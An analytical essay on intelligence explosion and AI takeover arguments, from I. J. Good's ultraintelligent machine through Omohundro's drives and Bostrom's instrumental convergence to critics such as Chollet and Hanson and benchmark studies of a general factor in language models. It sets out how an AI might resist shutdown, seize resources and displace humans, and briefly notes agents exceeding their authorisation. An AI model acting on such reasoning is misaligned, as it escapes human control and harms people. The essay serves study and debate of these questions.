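# Intelligence explosion arguments: their conception of intelligence and the question of AI greed and dominance

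## The argument and the assumptions its critics dispute

According to the intelligence explosion argument, machines able to design better machines would soon far surpass human intelligence. The British statistician I. J. Good named the argument and gave it its best-known form in the 1960s. From the 2000s, other writers extended it to a takeover in which the machines take power and resources from humans, who may not survive. Some critics think the argument rests on a mistaken idea of intelligence. Some think its defenders wrongly attribute the greed and rivalry of evolved animals to machines, and some doubt that humans and machines would have anything scarce to fight over.

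### Good's argument

Good, who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, returned to the idea of an explosion several times. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could then probably match a human baby, and a little more money would get them to "the baby Newton". They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

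A widely quoted passage on the intelligence explosion comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most writers date to 1965. Good (1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argues that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good finds it curious that people seldom make this point outside science fiction.

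Later writers usually say "superintelligence" where Good said "ultraintelligent machine", and they define it slightly less strictly, as a system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. The process behind the explosion is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which in turn do the same. The term covers both a program that rewrites its own code and a laboratory where AI systems do some of the research and people do the rest.

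Much of Good's conclusion follows from his definition. A machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity must also beat its own builders at building machines. But it does not follow that much better designs remain to be found, or that each one will arrive sooner than the last. Good knew he was assuming something here. In 1962 he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. He also had to assume that people can build the first ultraintelligent machine. In a passage that the film-maker James Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, they could fairly probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

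Barrat complains that people who quote Good almost always drop the condition that the machine be docile. Examples are easy to find, such as the organism.earth collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, which stops at "need ever make". The missing condition is the only part of the passage that concerns the machine's conduct. It applies to the benefit, since in Good's wording the explosion happens whether or not the machine is docile, and docility determines whether humans can safely stop inventing things. It is a strange safety plan, because people are to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. Good had made the same distinction in 1959, when he described the explosion as coming first, followed by either utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he wrote, was to give them "the aim of serving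 human beings".

Good's 1965 paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But in a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat got from Good's former assistant, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He now thought that competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

### From explosion to takeover

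Good said little about why machines would take over, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro supplied a reason. Omohundro (2007), in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His example, in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to acquire more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. And because its goal involves only chess, it has no reason to care about people who get hurt along the way. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, later summarized the core of the argument by saying that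 most goals require physical and computational resources, and that more resources can usually produce a better outcome.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) tied this to the fate of humans in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Singularity Institute, the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They dismissed as science fiction the idea that machines would rebel because they resented their low status, as a primate might. The danger they saw was that humans need scarce resources to stay alive and AIs may have other uses for those resources. A superintelligent system that controlled enough robots could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If it found uses for that energy that served its goals better than keeping people alive, people would probably die.

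The philosopher Nick Bostrom then gave the argument its best-known form. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they help with something else. In his example, nearly everyone has a reason to file a tax return, but few people do it for its own sake. He builds two theses on this distinction. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating the decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. Together, the theses imply that even a superintelligence that cared only about pi would, in many situations, have a reason to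 acquire resources without limit and to remove anything that threatened it, including humans.

Joined to Good's argument, all this makes a chain of six steps:

1. Intelligence is a quantity, and machines can have more of it than humans.
2. More intelligence speeds its own growth, because building intelligent machines is itself work for intelligence.
3. More intelligence confers more power over the world.
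4. A powerful system seeks resources, whatever its final goal.
5. Humans need the same resources.
6. Humans lose them to the machines.

Authors differ on how much humans would lose. Yudkowsky and colleagues write of extinction, while Bostrom mostly makes the weaker claim that nobody can count on such a machine to leave human interests alone. They also differ on how many machines step 4 covers. Omohundro applies it to "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" and Bostrom to "many intelligent agents". Bostrom adds that rivals of similar strength, or a lack of cheap technology for gathering resources, could change the calculation. A defender of the takeover argument does not need Omohundro's broader claim, because one system that seeks resources would be enough if it were powerful enough.

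### The explosion claim and the takeover claim

Steps 1 and 2 make up the explosion claim, and neither includes a premise about what machines want. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, define an intelligence explosion without reference to motive, as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole. In Good's early versions of the argument, people direct the work, and the machine designs a better machine because someone asked it to.

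Good noticed one way in which a machine's motives could interfere with an intelligence explosion. A selfish machine, he wrote in 1962, might not want to replace itself by designing a much better one. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Omohundro, by contrast, expects machines to improve themselves unprompted and work around any barrier people put in the way. If he is right, an explosion would be harder to stop. But one could happen even if he is wrong, as long as people are willing to keep asking for better machines.

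The takeover claim, steps 3 to 6, requires the machines to have motives, or at least goals. One can accept the explosion and reject the takeover, as Good does by imagining a docile machine. The Yudkowsky paper also allows for this, although it warns of extinction. It says that an appropriately designed AI could help to eradicate disease and avert nuclear war. Yudkowsky and his coauthors describe their own research as an attempt to give AI benevolent motives that survive self-improvement. They fear the explosion because of the goals that the machines are likely to have when it starts.

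One can also expect AI to take control without expecting an intelligence explosion. In 1951 Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, lists this as an early argument for takeover and credits the specific mechanism of an explosion to Good's 1959 report. Turing did expect the machines to improve quickly, so a clearer example is a hypothetical one in which human engineers reach superintelligence after a century of ordinary research, with no help from AI. Bostrom's two theses would apply equally to that superintelligence, although no explosion had occurred.

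An intelligence explosion would make a takeover faster, and speed matters for two reasons. First, Yudkowsky and colleagues worry that an AI with humanlike research ability might reach superintelligence before researchers and policy-makers can develop adequate safety measures. Second, a system that pulls far ahead of everything else has no rivals, and Bostrom thinks the case for unlimited acquisition is clearest in that situation. If critics showed that intelligence grows slowly, it would follow that humans have more time and AI systems face more competition, but this would not refute the takeover claim.

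People often run the steps of the argument together. When the economist Bryan Caplan expressed doubts about the danger, Yudkowsky listed separate statements and asked which he denied. Caplan (2016) answered point by point. He readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", which is the practical implication of the orthogonality thesis, but found the rest of that item too full of jargon to judge.

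### Where the critics aim

Critics who say the argument misconceives intelligence dispute steps 1 to 3. The writer Kevin Kelly denies that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more of, and the AI researcher François Chollet denies that a mind can bootstrap itself, because he thinks intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture. Critics who say the argument projects human greed onto machines dispute step 4. The best known are the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who hold that the wish to dominate comes from evolution and that intelligence alone does not produce it. Critics who say the argument assumes scarcity dispute steps 5 and 6. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, for example, points out that most resources lie in space, where machines can go far more easily than people.

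The charge about greed needs some care, because defenders of the argument also warn against projecting human motives onto machines. Bostrom opens his paper with such a warning and borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Old magazine covers showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress because the artist assumed that a giant insect would be attracted to the same women he was. Bostrom adds that an artificial mind could have less human motives than any alien, since the alien would at least have evolved. Omohundro was less careful when he told his audience that the chess robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

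Much of the confusion comes from using one word for both greed and power-seeking. Greed is a motive, the desire for more resources or status for their own sake. Power-seeking is behaviour that gains or keeps control over resources or future options, whatever the motive. A miser and the founder of a children's hospital may both spend their lives raising money, but only the miser is greedy. The chess robot is like the founder because it seeks power only for the sake of chess. A critic who proves that machines would lack greed has therefore not refuted step 4, unless the critic also shows that machines without greed would have no other reason to gather resources. Similarly, an AI system that grabs resources in a test is not necessarily greedy.

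Expecting human motives in a machine is not always a mistake, because how far they carry over depends on how people build it. Bostrom allows that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit the motives of the original. Good seems to have had a similar thought in his 1998 note, in which, according to Barrat, he wrote that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image".

In late 2026, laboratories have to act on their answers to these questions. Anthropic and OpenAI report that AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, still under human direction, and accepting step 2 gives a laboratory a reason to slow that work down. Both companies have also disclosed cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, went beyond what people had authorised. If something like greed or a wish to dominate caused this, developers would need to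 find where in training it came from and remove it. If the agents overstepped because doing so helped with the task, an agent with a harmless task could do the same, and developers would have to limit what agents can access.

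## What "intelligence" has to mean

The first three steps of the argument are about intelligence, but people who warn of an explosion often don't define the word. In *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, a clip from a podcast interview, Chollet gives this as his first reason for doubting the idea. Explicit definitions exist, including Chollet's, but they differ on points that matter to the argument.

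### Performance or learning

The best-known formal definition comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In words, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks an action given everything it has seen so far. An environment, $\mu$, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on some fixed reference machine. The sum, $\Upsilon(\pi)$,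 is the agent's intelligence. Simple environments count for far more than complicated ones. If one environment takes a program of 10 bits and another takes 15, the first has a weight of 1/1,024, which is 32 times the second's weight of 1/32,768.

This looks like what step 1 needs, a single number that could be higher for a machine than for a human. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. A worse problem is that the number depends on the reference machine. Suppose one agent does well only in the 10-bit environment and another does equally well only in the 15-bit one. The first agent gets the higher score. But a different reference machine might have a built-in command that makes the second environment easy to describe, so that the first environment takes 15 bits and the second takes 10. The second agent then gets the higher score,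 although neither agent has changed.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself constructed reference machines that put nearly all the weight on environments where any departure from one chosen policy ends all reward forever. On such a machine, the chosen policy scores close to the maximum, however dull it is. They concluded that this measure of intelligence is entirely subjective. A defender of the explosion argument can reasonably reply that only worlds like this one matter, but accepting that means no longer ranking agents across all possible worlds, which was the formula's attraction.

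In 2008, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Kaj Sotala, summarising a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, explains that an optimisation process hits a small target in a large space of possibilities. Combining atoms at random will soon produce a molecule with some carbon in it, but probably won't produce a living cat before the end of the universe. Yudkowsky measures optimisation in bits. If only one outcome in 1,024 is as good as the one reached, the process has done 10 bits of optimisation.

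"Cross-domain" excludes narrow specialists. A beaver builds dams and a bee builds hives, but a human can learn to build both. "Efficient" means that an optimiser is more intelligent if it gets the same result with fewer resources. Evolution is a powerful optimiser, since it produced cats, but it takes hundreds of generations to do anything. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Evolution has no goals, so optimising in this sense doesn't require wanting anything, including power.

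Hanson distrusted the whole concept. Sotala reports that he objected that Yudkowsky had drawn it from a handful of events, most of them so long ago that reliable information is hard to get. Economists, by contrast, had tested their ideas about innovation and growth in many settings. Hanson's objection is a good reason not to base precise forecasts on the definition, though it doesn't show that the definition is wrong.

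Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, meaning how much skill it gains, over some range of tasks, for a given amount of experience and prior knowledge. Tasks that differ a lot from those the system has met before count for more. Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone because, with enough hand-written rules or practice games, a program can become excellent at chess and remain unable to do anything else. If two students start with no knowledge of Spanish or a related language such as Italian, and one reaches in ten lessons the level the other reaches in a hundred, the first has shown more intelligence.

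A definition based on skill and one based on learning can rank the same two players in opposite order. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing millions of games against itself, and became far stronger than any human. A talented child learns from far fewer games, so she may be more intelligent on Chollet's measure even though the program would easily beat her.

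A takeover would depend mostly on skill. A machine that could outmanoeuvre people would be a threat even if it had learned slowly. Learning efficiency matters when experience is scarce, for example when an experiment takes months or a situation has never come up before. A machine that needs millions of attempts to learn something can get them in Go, but not in seizing power in the real world.

### Chollet's case against general intelligence

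Chollet had already attacked the argument more broadly in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He calls intelligence "situational", meaning that it depends on its surroundings, and concludes that improving the brain alone cannot raise it indefinitely. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost paragraph by paragraph in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

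One of Chollet's arguments relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average over all possible problems. He infers that general intelligence does not exist, and that a problem-solving method only makes sense with respect to a specific problem.

Coin flips illustrate the theorem. Five flips can come out in 32 ways. Suppose all 32 sequences are equally likely, and the first four flips are heads. Only two sequences are left, one ending in heads and one in tails, and they are still equally likely. An observer can learn nothing about the fifth flip from the first four, so no method of predicting it can do better than chance.

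Yudkowsky replies that the real world isn't like this, because it has regularities that a method can exploit. His example is Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule assigns tails a probability of (*N* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) on the next flip. After four heads and no tails, that is (0 + 1)/(4 + 0 + 2), or 1/6.

The rule follows from assuming that the coin has some fixed but unknown bias $\theta$, the chance of heads, and that every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The chance of five heads in a row is then

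$$\int_0^1 \theta^5\, d\theta = \frac{1}{6}$$

and the chance of four heads followed by tails is

$$\int_0^1 \theta^4 (1-\theta)\, d\theta = \frac{1}{5} - \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{30}.$$

After four heads, another head is therefore five times as likely as tails, which gives tails its 1/6.

If all 32 sequences really were equally likely, the right estimate would be 1/2, not 1/6. So Laplace's rule does do worse in a world without regularities, but it doesn't lose much. The table compares it with two rules that never learn, giving each rule's probability of heads on the next flip after 1,000 flips that match the coin's true behaviour.

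| The coin | Fixed at 50% | Fixed at 73% | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lands heads 73% of the time | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| Lands heads 7% of the time | 50% | 73% | 7% |
| Is fair | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| Alternates strictly, with heads due next | 50% | 73% | 50% |

Laplace's rule is more general than either fixed rule, because it does well with a coin of any bias, even when the bias isn't specified in advance. A person is more general still, and would notice the alternation that Laplace's rule misses. Solomonoff induction is the most general of these, but it is an ideal method that no real computer can run. It can learn any pattern that a short program could produce, and it favours simple patterns for the same reason that Legg and Hutter's formula favours simple environments.

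The no free lunch step fails because the theorem treats every conceivable problem as equally important, including the vast majority that have no pattern at all. In the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, another critic of Chollet grants that a superintelligent machine would be helpless in a universe of pure randomness, but doesn't see why this matters in ours. Chollet is right that a method can only be general relative to some range of problems. But that range can be very wide, and the theorem doesn't stop a machine from covering more of it than a human does.

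Chollet's other arguments are empirical. He wrote in 2017 that every known intelligent system was highly specialised, and he could point to AI systems that only played Go or only sorted pictures. That argument is much less convincing now. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his 2025 book on intelligence, Blaise Agüera y Arcas finds it hard to see how today's AI is not already general. In his account, the contrast between "narrow" and "general" AI only arose when people began calling models that did one task, such as reading handwriting, "AI".

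Chollet also argued that human intelligence is specialised in being human. He suggested that a newborn human brain put into an octopus might not survive more than a few days, because it is built for a body with hands that grab and a mouth that sucks. Yudkowsky concedes that the part of the brain that controls movement may be too specialised to learn to use eight arms. But people have learned to drive cars, fly aeroplanes and walk on the Moon, which their ancestors never had to do, and he expects that they could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console.

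Another of Chollet's examples is feral children, who grow up without human company and, he says, never acquire language or other human behaviour. He admits the evidence is thin. Yudkowsky compares their case to human eyesight. The visual part of the brain needs light to develop properly because evolution could rely on light being present, not because the ability to see is stored in the surroundings. Evolution could also rely on adults to raise children. So the examples suggest that a human brain needs a culture, but they don't show how much of human intelligence the culture contains. They are also a poor analogy for language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

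Chollet adds that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve the world's great problems and take over the world, but they don't. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, partly agrees, noting that the individuals who changed history usually had more going for them than intelligence. He mentions the sad life of the prodigy William James Sidis. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all nearly the same. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, so his life can't show what such a brain could do. By Chollet's reasoning, the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets would prove that no human could reach the Moon. This is a good answer to anyone who treats human geniuses as an upper limit, but it doesn't show how much power a larger or faster mind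 would gain.

Chollet's most important argument is that a single AI will be no more able than a single person to build an intelligence greater than itself. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he points out that billions of human brains have come and gone, and none has done this. If superhuman AI arrives, he thinks civilisation as a whole will have built it, with the help of books, mathematics, computers and countless people.

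Yudkowsky answers that this would follow only if no single agent could get much further on a problem than civilisation had, and he cites Go as a counterexample. People had studied Go for many generations, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed them in three days without using any human games. He asks what is different about building AI. An obvious candidate is how easily results can be checked. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a computer can play out a game and determine for certain who won. AI research needs experiments, many of which are slow and expensive, and researchers can disagree about the results. In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky partly anticipates this. He accepts that any mind needs some experience to master a new problem, but points out that gaining it might take three days rather than three decades. Neither man's general argument can settle how much experience a machine would need, because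 that depends on what AI research is like and how much of it a computer can do without waiting for results from the outside world.

Barak suggests a way around the dispute. If engineers could simulate average people, but in greater numbers and at a higher speed, scientific discovery would go faster. No single machine would then have to rival civilisation, because the machines together would form something like one.

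### Intelligence as a property of groups

Some recent critics go further and argue that intelligence has always been social. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the idea of a single mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They hold that intelligence has many dimensions and depends on relationships, and that the meaning of "human scale" is unclear because human intelligence already belongs to groups.

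They support this with a history in which each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social organisation, not from a better individual brain. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people pass on knowledge, so that no generation had to start again. Writing, law and bureaucracy then allowed people to coordinate over longer periods than anyone could manage alone. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand their role in the wider economy, so in that respect the system was more intelligent than he was.

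Chollet also locates intelligence in civilisation, but he concludes that there will be no explosion, while Evans and colleagues think one has already begun. They expect it to involve billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents, and to look more like the growth of a city than the rise of a single mind.

For evidence they cite *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), an experiment that two of them carried out with other researchers. Kim, Lai and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They gave the same problems to ordinary chat models, including two built from the same base models as the reasoning models. Another language model then searched the written reasoning for four signs of conversation: asking and answering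 questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. Its judgements agreed substantially with those of a human rater.

On the same problems, and controlling for reasoning length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to include questions followed by answers, 21 points more likely to include a shift in perspective, and 19 points more likely to include a reconciliation of conflicting views. The gaps for QwQ-32B were larger, between 29 and 46 points on the four signs. Ordinary models showed little of this behaviour, whether small or very large. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly generated objections to its own ideas, while its counterpart went straight to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 also showed more of this conversational behaviour on harder problems.

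Kim and colleagues then tested whether the conversation helps. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they strengthened an internal feature associated with expressing surprise in conversation, and the model became more accurate. They also trained two small models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They rewarded only correct answers and formatting, but self-questioning and changes of perspective also increased. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early on.

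These experiments are decent evidence that arguing with itself helps a model reason, but much weaker evidence that intelligence is social by nature. The researchers intervened only in small models. All the models had also learned from human writing, which is full of argument, so it is not very surprising that they used argument when it helped. Each of these "societies" also exists inside one model. If a single model can hold the whole debate, it is hard to see why powerful AI would have to consist of many models.

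Even if it does, this may make little practical difference. Nine years before Evans and colleagues wrote, Yudkowsky argued in his reply to Chollet that it matters little whether one imagines a hundred agents or a single one, as long as the whole behaves from the outside as if it were pursuing a goal. Evans and colleagues come close to agreeing when they observe that a corporation or a state can act as one agent, in ways that none of its members fully controls. They also describe AI agents that copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results. A thousand copies of one model working on the same task would be a group in every relevant sense, but could still be as dangerous as a single mind.

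The disagreement is therefore about whether such a group would work toward a common aim. To prevent this, Evans and colleagues propose AI systems with different values that check one another, as branches of government do, with humans in some of the roles. If this worked, it would make a takeover harder, because the machines would have no common aim. But it would not prevent an intelligence explosion, and might even help cause one, since Evans and colleagues think that well-organised disagreement makes a group more intelligent.

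Yudkowsky is less impressed by groups. He cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov defeated thousands of people who coordinated their moves on an online forum, guided by four strong players. He blames the crowd's loss on the slowness of human speech, which makes it hard for many brains to work as one. But one online crowd is a poor test of what groups can do. Evans and colleagues say effective groups have hierarchy and a division of labour, and most online crowds have little of either. If slow speech is the problem, it should also limit groups of machines much less than groups of people.

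### One word for many skills

Hanson raised a different worry in a June 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*. People want everything around them to be better, he argued, but that is no reason to expect a grand theory of "betterness" whose discovery would improve everything at once. Betterness is mostly a fact about what people want. He thought "intelligence" might likewise be a word of praise for many separate abilities, with no single thing behind them to discover and increase. In the comments on his blog, Overcoming Bias, one reader quotes him as saying that a comprehensive theory of intelligence "is pretty much" a comprehensive theory of betterness.

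That reader thought the comparison ridiculous, because a better cup of tea and a better car have no mechanism in common, while the many kinds of intelligent behaviour might. This seems right, and learning from experience could plausibly be such a mechanism, since it is useful for almost every kind of intellectual work. But Hanson can accept that abilities share something, and his objection still has force if most progress comes from many separate improvements that each help with only a few tasks.

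In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander answered the related charge that the explosion argument treats intelligence as a Platonic essence, a perfect thing that exists apart from any particular ability. Alexander says that intelligence only has to exist in the fuzzy way that strength does. When people say that Mike Tyson is stronger than somebody's grandmother, they mean that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and so on, and they use one word because these abilities usually go together. It may be impossible to say whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win at boxing and the other at lifting. It may likewise be impossible to say whether Einstein was more intelligent than Beethoven, although Einstein was certainly more intelligent than a toddler.

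Alexander also explains what would prove him wrong. "Strength" would be a useless concept if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped anyone win a fight. Intelligence passes this test in humans. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. For comparison, the correlation between the strength of a person's two hands is 0.76.

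It is less clear that the same holds for machines. Alexander attributes part of the correlation among people to schooling, health and nutrition, which have no direct equivalent in a computer. His evidence for machines is that GPT-4 did better than its predecessors on both parts of the SAT, and that developers get improvements across many tasks by adding computing power and training data. That is enough to make it meaningful to call GPT-4 more intelligent than GPT-2, but it doesn't follow that a machine which matches a person on an exam will match that person at everything else.

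Alexander claims only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, and he says he has not shown that one will happen. He imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can use the steroids to get even stronger, and we can understand this without a theory of the essence of strength.

### The weakest notion that will do

The explosion claim requires much less than most of these definitions provide. Good described a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only one of those activities, designing machines. A system that does AI research better than people do, or does as much of it in less time or at lower cost, would be enough. That research includes having ideas, writing programs, running experiments and judging the results. In this minimal sense, one system is more intelligent than another if it gets more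 of this work done with the same resources.

This notion doesn't require what *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls the linear model, in which all minds fall on a single scale of intelligence. Nor does it require a mind that works in every possible environment. The system could be one model, a thousand copies of it, or a laboratory that includes people and all their tools. So the no free lunch theorem is no objection to it, and neither is the claim that intelligence belongs to groups. Two of the doubts remain. AI research may depend on slow experiments in the outside world, and progress may come from many separate improvements that each help with only a few tasks. Either would slow an explosion or stop it early, even if machines were much better researchers than people.

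For step 3 of the takeover claim, the machines must also be good at things that bring control, such as persuading people, breaking into computer systems, running factories and making long-term plans. Skill at AI research doesn't automatically include any of these. One could argue, with Alexander, that such abilities tend to come together, or that a system good enough at AI research could build another that has them, but both claims need their own evidence. Step 4 adds a different kind of requirement, that the machines be good at pursuing goals. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon suspect that the argument changes its notion of intelligence at this point. A system that was brilliant at AI research and mediocre at everything else could set off an intelligence explosion, but it could not take over the world unless it, or the people using it, built a successor with the missing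 skills.

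## Whether intelligence is a quantity that can feed its own growth

Step 2 of the argument is that more intelligence speeds its own growth. Plotting that growth requires a measure of intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless systems can at least be ranked from less to more intelligent, and they doubt that this is possible. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether people can be ranked this way, and some researchers now apply their methods to machines.

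### One scale or several

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Factor analysis estimates how few underlying quantities would account for this pattern. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance, a measure of how much the test-takers differ. If two tests have a correlation of $r$, this single number captures $(1+r)/2$ of the variance. That is all of the variance when the correlation is 1, 90% when it is 0.8, and half when the tests are uncorrelated. In humans, a general factor accounts for about 40% to 50% of the variance across many kinds of test.

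Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in machines. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and kept 591 after removing near-copies and withdrawn models. Each model had taken 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialised knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

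That figure is probably somewhat too high. Nine of the 12 tests came from a single collection of multiple-choice questions, and none tested spatial ability. The European history and American history tests correlated at 0.97, so they barely count as two tests. Ilić and Gignac's planned statistical model, with four groups of abilities under the general factor, also failed, and they chose a different one after exploring the data. But the similarity of the tests doesn't fully explain the figure, because the verbal tests in a standard human test battery are also similar and correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

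Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar pattern in benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Its *Benchmark scores are well correlated* covers 15 benchmarks. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of the same models was 0.79 when both belonged to the same category and 0.68 when they didn't. Its 2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found one large component in the scores and a much smaller one that was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on the smaller component, jokingly named after Anthropic's Claude models, tended to be good at the long tasks that AI agents carry out and bad at vision and mathematics.

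Epoch AI also publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one number. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch uses the models tested on several to estimate the benchmarks' relative difficulty. A model gets a higher index if it does well on harder benchmarks.

Some of this agreement arises because models improve over time. Models from 2025 beat models from 2020 at nearly everything, so a collection that spans several years will seem to have a strong general factor even if models released in the same month have quite different strengths. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) measured this effect in 19 models with scores on all five of his main benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance before he removed the steady improvement over time, and 77% afterward.

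Krakauer also suspects that the general factor is weakening. On four of the benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models arrived. The second figure comes from four models, which he acknowledges are too few to confirm a change.

Krakauer then subtracted the general factor. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, which he takes as a sign of specialisation. However, the subtraction itself produces most of this effect, because a model that is above expectation on some benchmarks then has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks of nearly equal weight, the remaining correlations must average about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pairs that remained positively correlated are more informative. They include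 competition mathematics with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic with programming.

Other researchers have found a different number of factors. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the first study of this kind was by Burnell and colleagues, who found three. The *ADELE technical blog* lists them as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and attributes the disagreement to changes in the models and to benchmark sets that cover too little. The number of factors is therefore uncertain, but nearly all of these studies find that a model that is better at one thing is usually better at others.

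The cause of the general factor matters to the explosion argument. If the factor reflects one underlying ability, then improving that ability would improve everything, including AI research. But developers train their models on much the same text, and each new model may benefit from many separate improvements at once. The factor would then summarise progress without causing it, and Hanson could still be right to suspect that "intelligence" is a word for many separate abilities. Ilić and Gignac report one finding that favours a common cause, a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Making a model larger does seem to help with many things together, although the gains slowed above about 10 billion parameters.

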